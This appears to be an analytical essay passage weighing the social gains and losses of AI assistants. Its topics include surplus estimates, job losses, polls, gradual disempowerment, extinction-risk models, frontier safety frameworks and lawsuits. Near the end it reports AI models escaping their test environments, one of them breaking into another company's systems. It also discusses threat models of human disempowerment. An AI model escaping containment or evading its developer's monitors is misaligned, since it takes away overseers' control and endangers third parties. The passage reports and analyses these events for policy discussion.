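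Losing a skill can also inflate the estimated surplus. Suppose a programmer has used an assistant for so long that he can no longer find his own errors. He will demand more to give it up than he would have two years ago, and a survey will record the difference as a gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the loss of expertise among the effects their estimate leaves out, but in a case like his, the loss would raise the estimate.

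### A town of a hundred people

An invented example shows how far measured surplus can be from the true total. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 use an assistant. Each user gains 10 units from having access but loses 5 from everyone's combined use, perhaps because the local paper has fewer reporters and the school has stopped setting essays. The 40 non-users lose 12 units each, because they suffer the same changes and some also lose work or find that an office they used to ring no longer answers the phone.

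| | People | From own access | From everyone's use | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 60 | +10 each | −5 each | +300 |
| Non-users | 40 | 0 | −12 each | −480 |
| Town | 100 | +600 | −780 | −180 |

An economist who surveys the 60 users will report a surplus of 600, because each would want 10 to give up access. Their answers leave out the 5 that each loses from what others do, since that loss would continue even without access. The true total, which also includes the 12 lost by each of the 40 non-users, is −180. It turns positive if non-users lose less than 7.5 each, since users gain 300 on balance. It also turns positive if non-users still lose 12 each but users gain more than 13 each from access.

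Each of these users is still 5 better off than if the assistant had never arrived, so they are not in a trap. If everyone's use cost each of them 11 instead of 5, they would be in a trap. Each would be worse off by 1 but would still refuse to quit for less than 10, and the survey total would still be +600.

The measure can also go up while nobody's life improves. Suppose a user who quits would lose as much as the other non-users do, perhaps because the school now sends all its notices through the assistant. Quitting would take her from +5 to −12, so she would want 17 in compensation. The measured surplus would rise to 1,020, but the town's total would still be −180. Bursztyn and colleagues make the same point about social media, where a company can increase demand by making life harder for people who stay away.

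The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about real assistants, and with different numbers the survey would understate the benefit. If everyone's use had brought each of the 100 people a gain of 4, say through cheaper medicines, the true total would have been 1,000. But the split between users and non-users is realistic. In late 2025, by the estimate that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, 56% of American adults used generative AI. Their surveys estimate the monetary value of what those people gain. Nobody has estimated the value of what the other 44% gain or lose, and the studies of learning, elections and friendship don't supply it either, because hardly any of them followed people who don't use assistants.

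### Winners who could pay

Adding up gains and losses across the town also treats it as one person, who loses in one place and gains in another. Postman rejected this view of technology because he thought there were always winners and losers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way around this problem. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

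The town fails the test because the users gain only 300 in total, and compensating the 40 non-users would take 480. If the non-users lost 6 each, the town would pass, because the users could pay them 240 and keep 60. But the test requires only that the users could pay. If they don't, the town still counts as having improved, even though 40 people are worse off. Postman warned that the winners "always try to persuade the losers that they are really winners", and a positive total would help them do it.

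Amartya Sen objected that the compensation test is either unconvincing or unnecessary. The losers get no comfort from knowing that the winners could have compensated them but didn't. If the winners did compensate them, nobody has lost, and the improvement is clear without a special test.

The best defence of accepting every change whose gains exceed its losses is that a society goes through many changes, and someone who loses from one will probably gain from another. Nearly everyone may therefore be better off in the long run. This is reasonable if the losses fall on different people each time, but it works badly if they keep falling on the same people. For example, a graduate who can't get a first job at 22 may have less experience at 27 and less chance of a senior post at 35.

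Measuring value in dollars may also give rich people's preferences more weight, because a rich person can turn down $100 more easily than a poor one. This is less of a problem here, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly associated with how much people valued AI.

### Jobs that nobody was hired for

The losers whom people worry about most are workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a retraining non-profit. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

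It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed, according to the report. The timing also suggests other causes, because April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, and few employers can have reorganised their offices around it by then. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Job advertisements give a better clue. In industries that use AI widely, the share for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

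Other studies find less evidence that AI is reducing employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among these graduates in June, July and August 2026 didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. They also found no significant increase when they counted people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab saw no clear link between AI use and employment in October. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

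These findings can be reconciled, since a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst but now manages a café is missing from the white-collar figures without being unemployed. More generally, the labour-market analyst Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, thinks that AI will greatly disrupt which jobs people do, often unpleasantly and with lower wages for those affected, even if the total number of jobs hardly changes. On that view, the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the harm to workers.

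It also makes them hard to compensate. A laid-off worker can be identified through a former employer and a last payslip, but nobody can say which 1.5 million people would have had the missing jobs. Those people, like the café manager, may not know it themselves.

Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started in June with more than $500 million for education and training, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of those who gain from AI are paying. Divided among 1.5 million people, $500 million would be about $330 each. It is also less than 0.3% of the surplus that American users are estimated to get from AI in one year. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the group wants to train people for new careers and has never offered to compensate them for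 their losses. Still, it shows how far actual compensation falls short of what is possible.

Larger payments might not be enough either. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash to make up for lost jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He also thinks workers get better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them, an advantage that cash payments don't provide.

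### Asking people directly

If estimates of society's gains and losses are so doubtful, one could ask people instead. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

That result is clear, but it is about a different question. Someone can think that AI has done more good than harm and still want it to slow down. The 64% also can't all be people who avoid AI. If 56% of adults use it, at least 20% must both use it and think it is developing too fast, unless the two surveys reached very different people. Some of these users may be in a trap like the one on campus, and others may like today's assistants but fear later ones.

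Answers also change with the wording. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1*, 75% of parents favoured a pause and 25% opposed it, so none were counted as unsure. Among the parents Bursztyn and colleagues studied, only 44% preferred, before any warning, that no student use AI at all. A pause is milder than a return to learning without AI, so the two results may be compatible. The Institute is a think tank that campaigns on family policy, and it published the poll to support its position.

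Even a perfect poll would show only how many people gain or lose, not how much. In the invented town, 60 people are better off with the assistant and 40 are worse off, so a majority would vote to keep it. But the town loses overall, because the 40 lose more in total than the 60 gain. Someone who asks whether "we" gain more than we lose therefore has to say whether "we" means most of us or all of us added together, and Griffin's wording fits both.

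### Goods that resist a common unit

In the town, every gain and loss was measured in the same unit, so they were easy to add up. Real gains and losses include a patient's extra years of life, a pupil's understanding of fractions, a well-reported council meeting and a neighbour who notices when someone stops calling. It may be impossible to measure these on one scale.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether the value of two options can be measured on a common scale. Suppose that neither option is better than the other. If they were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. If a small improvement doesn't make it better, the two weren't equal, and no common scale measures them. Raz called such options incommensurable.

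Assistants might help 300 more people a year in a district claim benefits they are entitled to, while the district's only newspaper closes because people also get their news from assistants. Many residents would hesitate to call this better or worse than before. Hardly any of them would be persuaded if assistants helped 301 people instead, so the situations before and after don't seem to have been equal.

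An economist would reply that people make such choices constantly. A health service that pays for one drug and refuses another has in effect put a price on a year of life, and a district that subsidised its newspaper would be putting a price on reporting. These prices exist even if nobody states them, and leaving them unstated may hide bad decisions. That is a good reason to state them, but it doesn't show that they measure anything. A woman who becomes a cellist when she could have been a surgeon hasn't discovered that music is worth more than surgery, and choosing surgery would have been just as reasonable. Two districts could likewise make opposite decisions about the same newspaper without either having miscalculated.

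Adding up valuations also works poorly for people who refuse to trade at all. When 12% of users turn down $500, the survey records them as valuing AI at $500. Some of them probably would have accepted $600. But if a researcher offered one of the widows $500 never to ring her neighbour again, she would most likely find the offer insulting, and a larger figure would not describe her reaction any better.

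The benefits of vaccines outweigh their drawbacks on any reasonable set of weights. The same may be true of a few uses of assistants, such as explaining a benefits form to someone who had nobody else to ask. For assistants as a whole, the gains and losses are of very different kinds and neither side is obviously small, even without counting the small chances of catastrophe. Even if they accept the same studies, a person who cares most about health and convenience will probably say that society gains more than it loses, while one who cares most about independent thought and local ties may say the opposite.

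## Why the questions do not settle a deployment decision

Even if people agreed on how to weigh health against independent thought, and decided that society gains from assistants overall, a company deciding whether to release a new model or a head teacher deciding whether to switch on an assistant for twelve-year-olds would still not know what to do. They would need an operational criterion, a test that names what to measure, the threshold, who decides, and what follows from the result. With the alcohol limit for drivers, for example, the police measure the alcohol, the law sets the number, a court decides, and the driver loses the licence. Griffin's three questions supply none of these.

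Postman's questions don't include a numerical threshold for release or an official to apply it, but someone could add both. The questions also leave open what the alternative to a release is and which values should count in judging it, and those gaps would be harder to fill.

### If a rival would release it anyway

Suppose a company predicts that its new companion app would seriously harm 1,000 teenagers a year. If it doesn't release the app, nine in ten of the people who would have used it sign up with a rival whose app is just as harmful. Then 900 teenagers are still harmed, and 100 are spared. If the rival's app is 20% more harmful, 1,080 are harmed, and holding back seems to have made things worse. The third question compares a society that has the technology with one that doesn't, but this company can't bring about a society without it.

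In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this pressure to spread through the whole economy. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to firms that hand control to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competition might also lead a developer to release a system even after discovering a safety risk.

The rival argument is flawed because every company can use it. If five companies each reason that the other four would serve the teenagers, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little harm, yet together they cause all of it. The title of *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) refers to this kind of situation, in which each party does what suits it best and all end up worse off. The argument also relies on a forecast that the company has a motive to believe, and rivals may in fact take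 months to fill the gap or never fill it completely. A company that publicly explains why it held back also makes it harder for the others to claim ignorance.

The first question stands up to the rival argument better than the third. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought this did not settle the matter, because George himself would be doing the work. A company might likewise refuse to sell a harmful app to children, whatever its rivals do. The third question suits a legislature quite well, because a legislature can stop all the companies in its country at once.

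### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, too many other things depended on the car for it to be changed easily.

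The three questions are about consequences as if these could already be observed, so they are hard to answer when the answers would be most useful. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), scholars have observed that generative AI spread faster than policy developed, and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a technology can become hard to reverse even before it works. If a firm expects AI to do a job in five years, it has less reason to train juniors now, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the AI more necessary.

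Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. A company could follow this advice by opening an assistant to one age group in one country for a fixed six-month period. Croy objects that this remedy requires the foresight Collingridge thought impossible. Keeping a decision reversible costs money, and someone has to judge how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it.

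Croy's own conclusion is more moderate. He thinks developers should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, and that foresight comes in degrees. It was much easier to forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 than those of a car in 1908. Assistants are probably somewhere in between, since people already know something about calculators, search engines and television. Croy also quotes Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of teaching by computer, who predicted in 1979 that by 2020 or shortly afterwards a sophisticated computer tutor would hold the sort of dialogue with students that Socrates wanted. The pupils in the Turkish experiment were practising with GPT Tutor in 2023. But Suppes was forecasting what a tutor could do, and the losses in that experiment came from how pupils used a plain chatbot.

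People could ask the three questions every year, and "we don't know yet" seems like a useful answer, because it is a reason to avoid anything that can't be undone. But the advice to keep decisions reversible comes from Collingridge, and someone who had only the three questions could easily mistake an unknown consequence for a harmless one.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions another way out of the dilemma, which is to predict early both what might happen if nobody regulates a technology and which rules future people would accept. This assumes that what they would accept is a good guide to what we should do now.

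### A yardstick that moves

Postman gave a reason to doubt that assumption. He said in Denver that each technology leads people to value some things over others. On his account, the "television person" values immediacy over history, and the "computer person" values information over knowledge. If he was right, people who ask in twenty years whether assistants were worth it will judge by values that assistants helped form.

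Philosophers now study this as techno-moral change. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) gives the example of the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Most Dutch general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives because these often failed, and the doctors didn't want to share responsibility for the resulting abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same worry about abortion now gave doctors a reason to prescribe it. Over the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable and women's sexual autonomy became a firm moral principle.

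The pill didn't cause all this alone. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that people's values had already begun to shift before it arrived in about 1963. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were taking it, and he doubts that they all wanted a looser morality. Still, if a Dutch committee had asked in 1963 whether the pill's consequences would be humanistic, it might well have said no, judging by the dominant morality of the day. Most of the members' grandchildren would probably think that was a bad mistake.

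Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs. It can:

- add or remove options;
- change the costs of a decision;
- make new relationships possible;
- change what people in a relationship expect of each other;
- shift the balance of power between them;
- change how people see a situation.

In one of their examples, people who had only a wired telephone at home didn't have to explain why nobody could reach them when they were out, but people with mobile phones do. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) adds that concepts help to bring about moral change. For example, until "brain death" came to count as a kind of death, surgeons could not take organs from bodies that would once have counted as alive.

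Assistants could change expectations as the mobile phone did. Once anyone can have a contract checked in a minute, someone who signs a bad one may get less sympathy, and a doctor who doesn't consult an assistant may look negligent. Swierstra's phrase for this is "Can sometimes implies ought". The new duty might be an improvement. Van de Poel's *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022) gives an existing example from AI, where explainability has become a value because machine learning is so opaque.

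Swierstra notices that supporters and opponents of a new technology usually both judge it by the morality of their own time. Supporters say that it will serve existing values, and opponents say that it threatens them. People answering Griffin's second question will tend to do the same, taking "humanistic" to mean whatever they admire today.

Judgement is still possible. Danaher and Sætra stress that they describe changes in what people believe is good, and that what is actually good may stay the same. Van de Poel allows a change in values to be judged as progress, regress, neither, or unknown. A critic can therefore say now that a future in which nobody could follow an argument would be worse, even if the people living in it were content.

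Postman's four criteria also have an advantage here. People need to reason and argue with one another to find out whether a change in their values is an improvement, so a technology that damages those abilities also damages the means of correcting every other mistake. This seems a good reason to give rational thought and democratic processes some priority over other values. But it doesn't settle whether smaller changes would be bad, such as people expecting their friends to be as patient as an assistant.

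### One assistant, thousands of uses

Most of the evidence about assistants concerns particular uses, but a decision to release one usually covers all of its uses. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant. Of these, 9,000 gain 1 unit each, and the other 1,000, who use it differently, lose 5 each. Society gains 4,000 on balance, so the answer to the third question is yes. But a version that refused the harmful use and kept the rest would produce a gain of 9,000. The third question compares the assistant with having no assistant, whereas a developer chooses among many versions, several of which may produce a net gain.

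Postman's 1985 definition of a medium as the use people make of a technology suggests asking the three questions about each use separately. That works well when the uses come in separate products, since a school can buy a tutor without buying a companion. It works less well when people do everything in the same chat window, like the pupils who could ask for either an explanation or the answer.

Dividing an assistant by its uses also assumes that the uses stay the same. Qadri and colleagues argue that a technology reshapes the practices it enters. People used to look something up by finding a source and reading it, and assistants are combining the search and the answer into one step. Danaher and Sætra mention that people also adapt technologies to new purposes, and that effects spread from one part of life to another. In one analysis they cite, effective contraception weakened the taboo on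 sex outside marriage, some couples then had children without marrying, and this also became more acceptable. Someone who judged contraceptives only by their intended use would have missed these effects.

Dividing the uses of AI assistants too finely is also risky. The smaller the use, the more likely it is to look harmless, and a society can approve many such uses without considering their combined effect.

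### When every step passes

Suppose a town council employs 400 people and over ten years gives their work to AI systems, one post at a time. Each time, the service gets faster and cheaper, and the person who leaves finds another job. Each of the 400 decisions might pass the third question, but by the end no employees are left who could warn a journalist that the council is doing something wrong, or go on strike.

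Kulveit and colleagues make this kind of argument about whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them going. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a practical reason to look after them, but that reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

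*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that losses of human influence in one area would make losses in others more likely. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and so win rules that let them replace more. People might remain comfortable for a long time while this happened. In the milder version, called relative disempowerment, the economy booms and people keep their purchasing power, but their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the worst version, people can no longer afford land, energy or other basic necessities because AI systems outbid them.

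Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means making an AI system do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system separately would not be enough to stop the process. The council's 400 systems, for example, might all do exactly as instructed without stopping it. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

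The argument is a forecast, and parts of it are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues along with a similar account by Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also depend on AI replacing people across most of the economy, but employment studies so far disagree about whether it has replaced many at all. States funded by oil are a rough historical comparison, because they too can manage without taxing their citizens much. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive the loss of some incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe, although Norway still needs its people's work.

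Griffin's third question covers the total, since it is about society and not about one post at the council. Postman said of a new medium that "it changes everything", so he would have understood the worry about the total. But whoever approves the 312th replacement never has to answer a question about all 400. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on how to measure disempowerment, and without such a measure nobody is responsible for the total.

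### A small chance of ruin

Some people think that advanced AI could kill everyone. That loss would not be a displacement, because nothing would replace what was lost, so a list of what assistants have displaced would not reveal this risk. A society that ran a 5% risk of extinction and survived would report a gain, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely may think he made a good decision.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much of this risk is worth taking. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance that humanity dies out. People in the model should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. That holds until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk (10% ÷ 1%). For an average American, Jones puts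 a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6, so the model favors continuing.

As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to a little more consumption, so the ratio rises. Jones first assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being (log utility). The ratio then rises by 1 each time consumption multiplies by about 2.72, which takes ten years at this rate of growth. Going from 6 to 10 takes four such steps, or 40 years, and leaves people about 55 times richer. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is about 67%, so in the model it is best to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

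Jones isn't recommending this. He says his risk figures are "completely made up", and small changes in them reverse the result. If the annual risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so people should stop at once. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster as people get richer, as many economists assume, then even at a 1% risk they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

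Longer lives justify accepting more risk than greater wealth does. In a second model, where people face the whole risk at once and the benefit of wealth again fades quickly, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for rapid growth. If AI would also halve the death rate, they should accept up to 29%. Jones explains that years of life gained are in the same units as years of life lost, whereas very rich people get little from becoming richer.

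In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones admits that many people would disagree, understandably, since in the second case survivors could have children and rebuild. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people give no weight to future generations. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

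Models like these show how the third question could include catastrophe. People can treat the risk as a loss, multiply the size of that loss by its probability, and add the result to the other gains and losses. But in Jones's first model the decision changes completely between a risk of 1% and one of 2%, and no trial with pupils or voters can show which is nearer the truth. The first question may be more useful here, because everyone would bear the risk, including people who have never used an assistant and never agreed to the bargain. That is a moral objection whatever the exact probability.

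The risk also depends mostly on what developers build next. A head teacher who switches on an assistant adds almost nothing to that risk beyond a small payment towards the next model. In that respect her decision is like one of the council's 400.

### Who "we" are

By the time a pupil types a question into an assistant, a developer has trained the model, a software firm has built a product on it, a school district has bought the product, and a teacher has set the homework. Any of them could ask whether society gains more than it loses, but each could reasonably assume that the question was for somebody else. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* quotes research by Gogoll and colleagues, who found that developers often think ethical questions are for somebody else.

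Political theorists have long discussed a "problem of many hands", in which so many people share responsibility for a result that none of them acts. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that this happens partly because no single person has the information needed to act well. In the school, the developer could see how pupils use the assistant but not their exam results, the teacher sees the results but not the conversations, and a parent may see neither.

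*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI, in which companies have every reason to move fast and governments fall behind. Van de Poel asks who has the right to judge whether a change in values is good, and whether experts or a democratic process should decide, but he leaves the question open.

"We" most naturally means the public, acting through its elected representatives. Postman would probably have agreed, since he said that technological change was "too important to be left entirely in the hands of Bill Gates". But knowing who shouldn't decide alone doesn't settle what a parliament should do when a foreign company releases an assistant overnight, or what a teacher should do about it the following Monday.

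### Questions for citizens

Many of these complaints may miss what Postman was trying to do. At the start of the Denver talk, he said of the special problems of a technological age, "I do not have the wisdom to say what we ought to do". He offered his audience only some things to know before they tackled those problems. The only licence he proposed was for people who wanted to talk about the new information technologies. If it were up to him, he said, they would first have to show some knowledge of what the alphabet, the mechanical clock, the printing press and the telegraph had done to society and the mind.

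On this defence, the three questions belong in a classroom or a public meeting. A regulator needs a threshold, which would end the discussion a teacher wants to start. The vague "we" is less of a fault there, because citizens are supposed to think about society as a whole and argue about who belongs in it. They also don't need to know what a rival company would do. Postman wanted his listeners to ask promoters of computers, "What interests do you represent?" and to whom they hoped to give power. An ordinary voter can put those questions to a company or a minister without any data.

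Swierstra similarly wants researchers to write scenarios about how a new technology might change everyday morality, in places such as families or hospitals, and to discuss them openly with the public. This seems a good use for Griffin's questions too. A class could discuss whether the pupils would mind if, in ten years, nobody wrote a condolence letter without help, and they could learn from the argument without reaching a verdict.

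The defence fits the questions better than it fits Postman, who delivered plenty of verdicts, above all about television. He also told the same Denver audience that capitalists need to be "carefully watched and disciplined". Educated citizens may be enough for the watching, but discipline requires rules and someone with the power to enforce them, and he didn't say what the rules should be.

Education may build support for a rule more than it changes individual choices. Reading about the Turkish experiment made American parents more supportive of a ban for everyone, but hardly changed what they would do for their own child without one.

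## How the questions could be turned into deployment criteria

Some organisations already have procedures for deciding whether to release or allow a technology. AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and Amish churches decide whether their members may have a telephone. Neither group set out to answer Griffin's questions, but their procedures show which parts of the questions can become rules.

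### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates models by what they could do in a few dangerous fields, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development for a model that reaches "Critical". A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

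Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold led OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards but did not prevent its release.

OpenAI tightened its procedures after a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation on 20 September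 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the training job didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. According to the report, a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

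The automatic stop is a complete operational criterion. If the monitors detect any internet connection, software ends the training job. The rule can be this exact because everyone at the company agrees that a model in training should not be connected to the internet.

Where matters are less clear, OpenAI hopes to rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case has no numerical threshold to meet, so the strictness of the test depends on what its reviewers find convincing.

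Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question of whether society gains more than it loses. Anthropic writes that it wants the benefits of its models to outweigh the downsides for the world at large, and that its published risk reports will explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company also lists capability thresholds. One is reached when a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use catastrophic weapons. Another is reached when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress runs at twice its normal pace. If the computing power and efficiency behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, twice the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

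Anthropic has also accepted a version of the argument that a rival would release the model anyway. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but a threshold that binds a company only when its rivals accept it is unlikely to stop a release until they do.

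Outsiders can grade the companies' work but cannot enforce anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but all three remained free to release models.

### What the law requires

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists the ways this could happen, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing these risks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can fine it for not keeping to them, but the law doesn't prohibit releasing a model above a particular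 level of risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report critical incidents and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further on outside oversight. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

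GovAI says that companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act. That probably explains why the state laws focus on the same dangers.

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This covers much of the first question, because organisations must identify who might lose from the system's use.

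But the Act sets no level of harm at which the organisation has to give up the system. The organisation notifies a regulator of the result but doesn't need permission. High-risk uses in schools include marking pupils' work and deciding admissions, so an assistant that only explains fractions may not count as high-risk. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

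### A lawsuit to stop new models

Four American non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

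Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are developing AI that improves itself and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

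Much of the plaintiffs' evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies. The plaintiffs quote the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and add that Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but the statements don't measure it. Amodei's figure is about the future of AI in general, so it doesn't show how much risk any one new model adds.

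The court would decide, without a numerical threshold, whether the practices are unlawful, unfair or a nuisance, and could then order the companies to stop. This test is closest to Griffin's question about the bargain, because a public nuisance harms people whether or not they agreed to it.

A court order would bind five rivals at once, which would weaken the excuse that somebody else would release the model anyway. It would not bind DeepSeek or Mistral, though, because they are not defendants. Companies that slowed down together without an order might end up in court. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

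The plaintiffs in two other cases want less than a halt. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A court could check whether an overseer exists, but it would struggle to check whether a model is aligned with human values, because nobody knows how to measure that.

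### What these procedures miss

These policies and proposals mainly address severe harm, and most don't cover displacement. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on society. If the non-profits got everything they asked for, today's assistants would presumably keep running, pupils could still paste their homework into them, and local papers would still lose readers.

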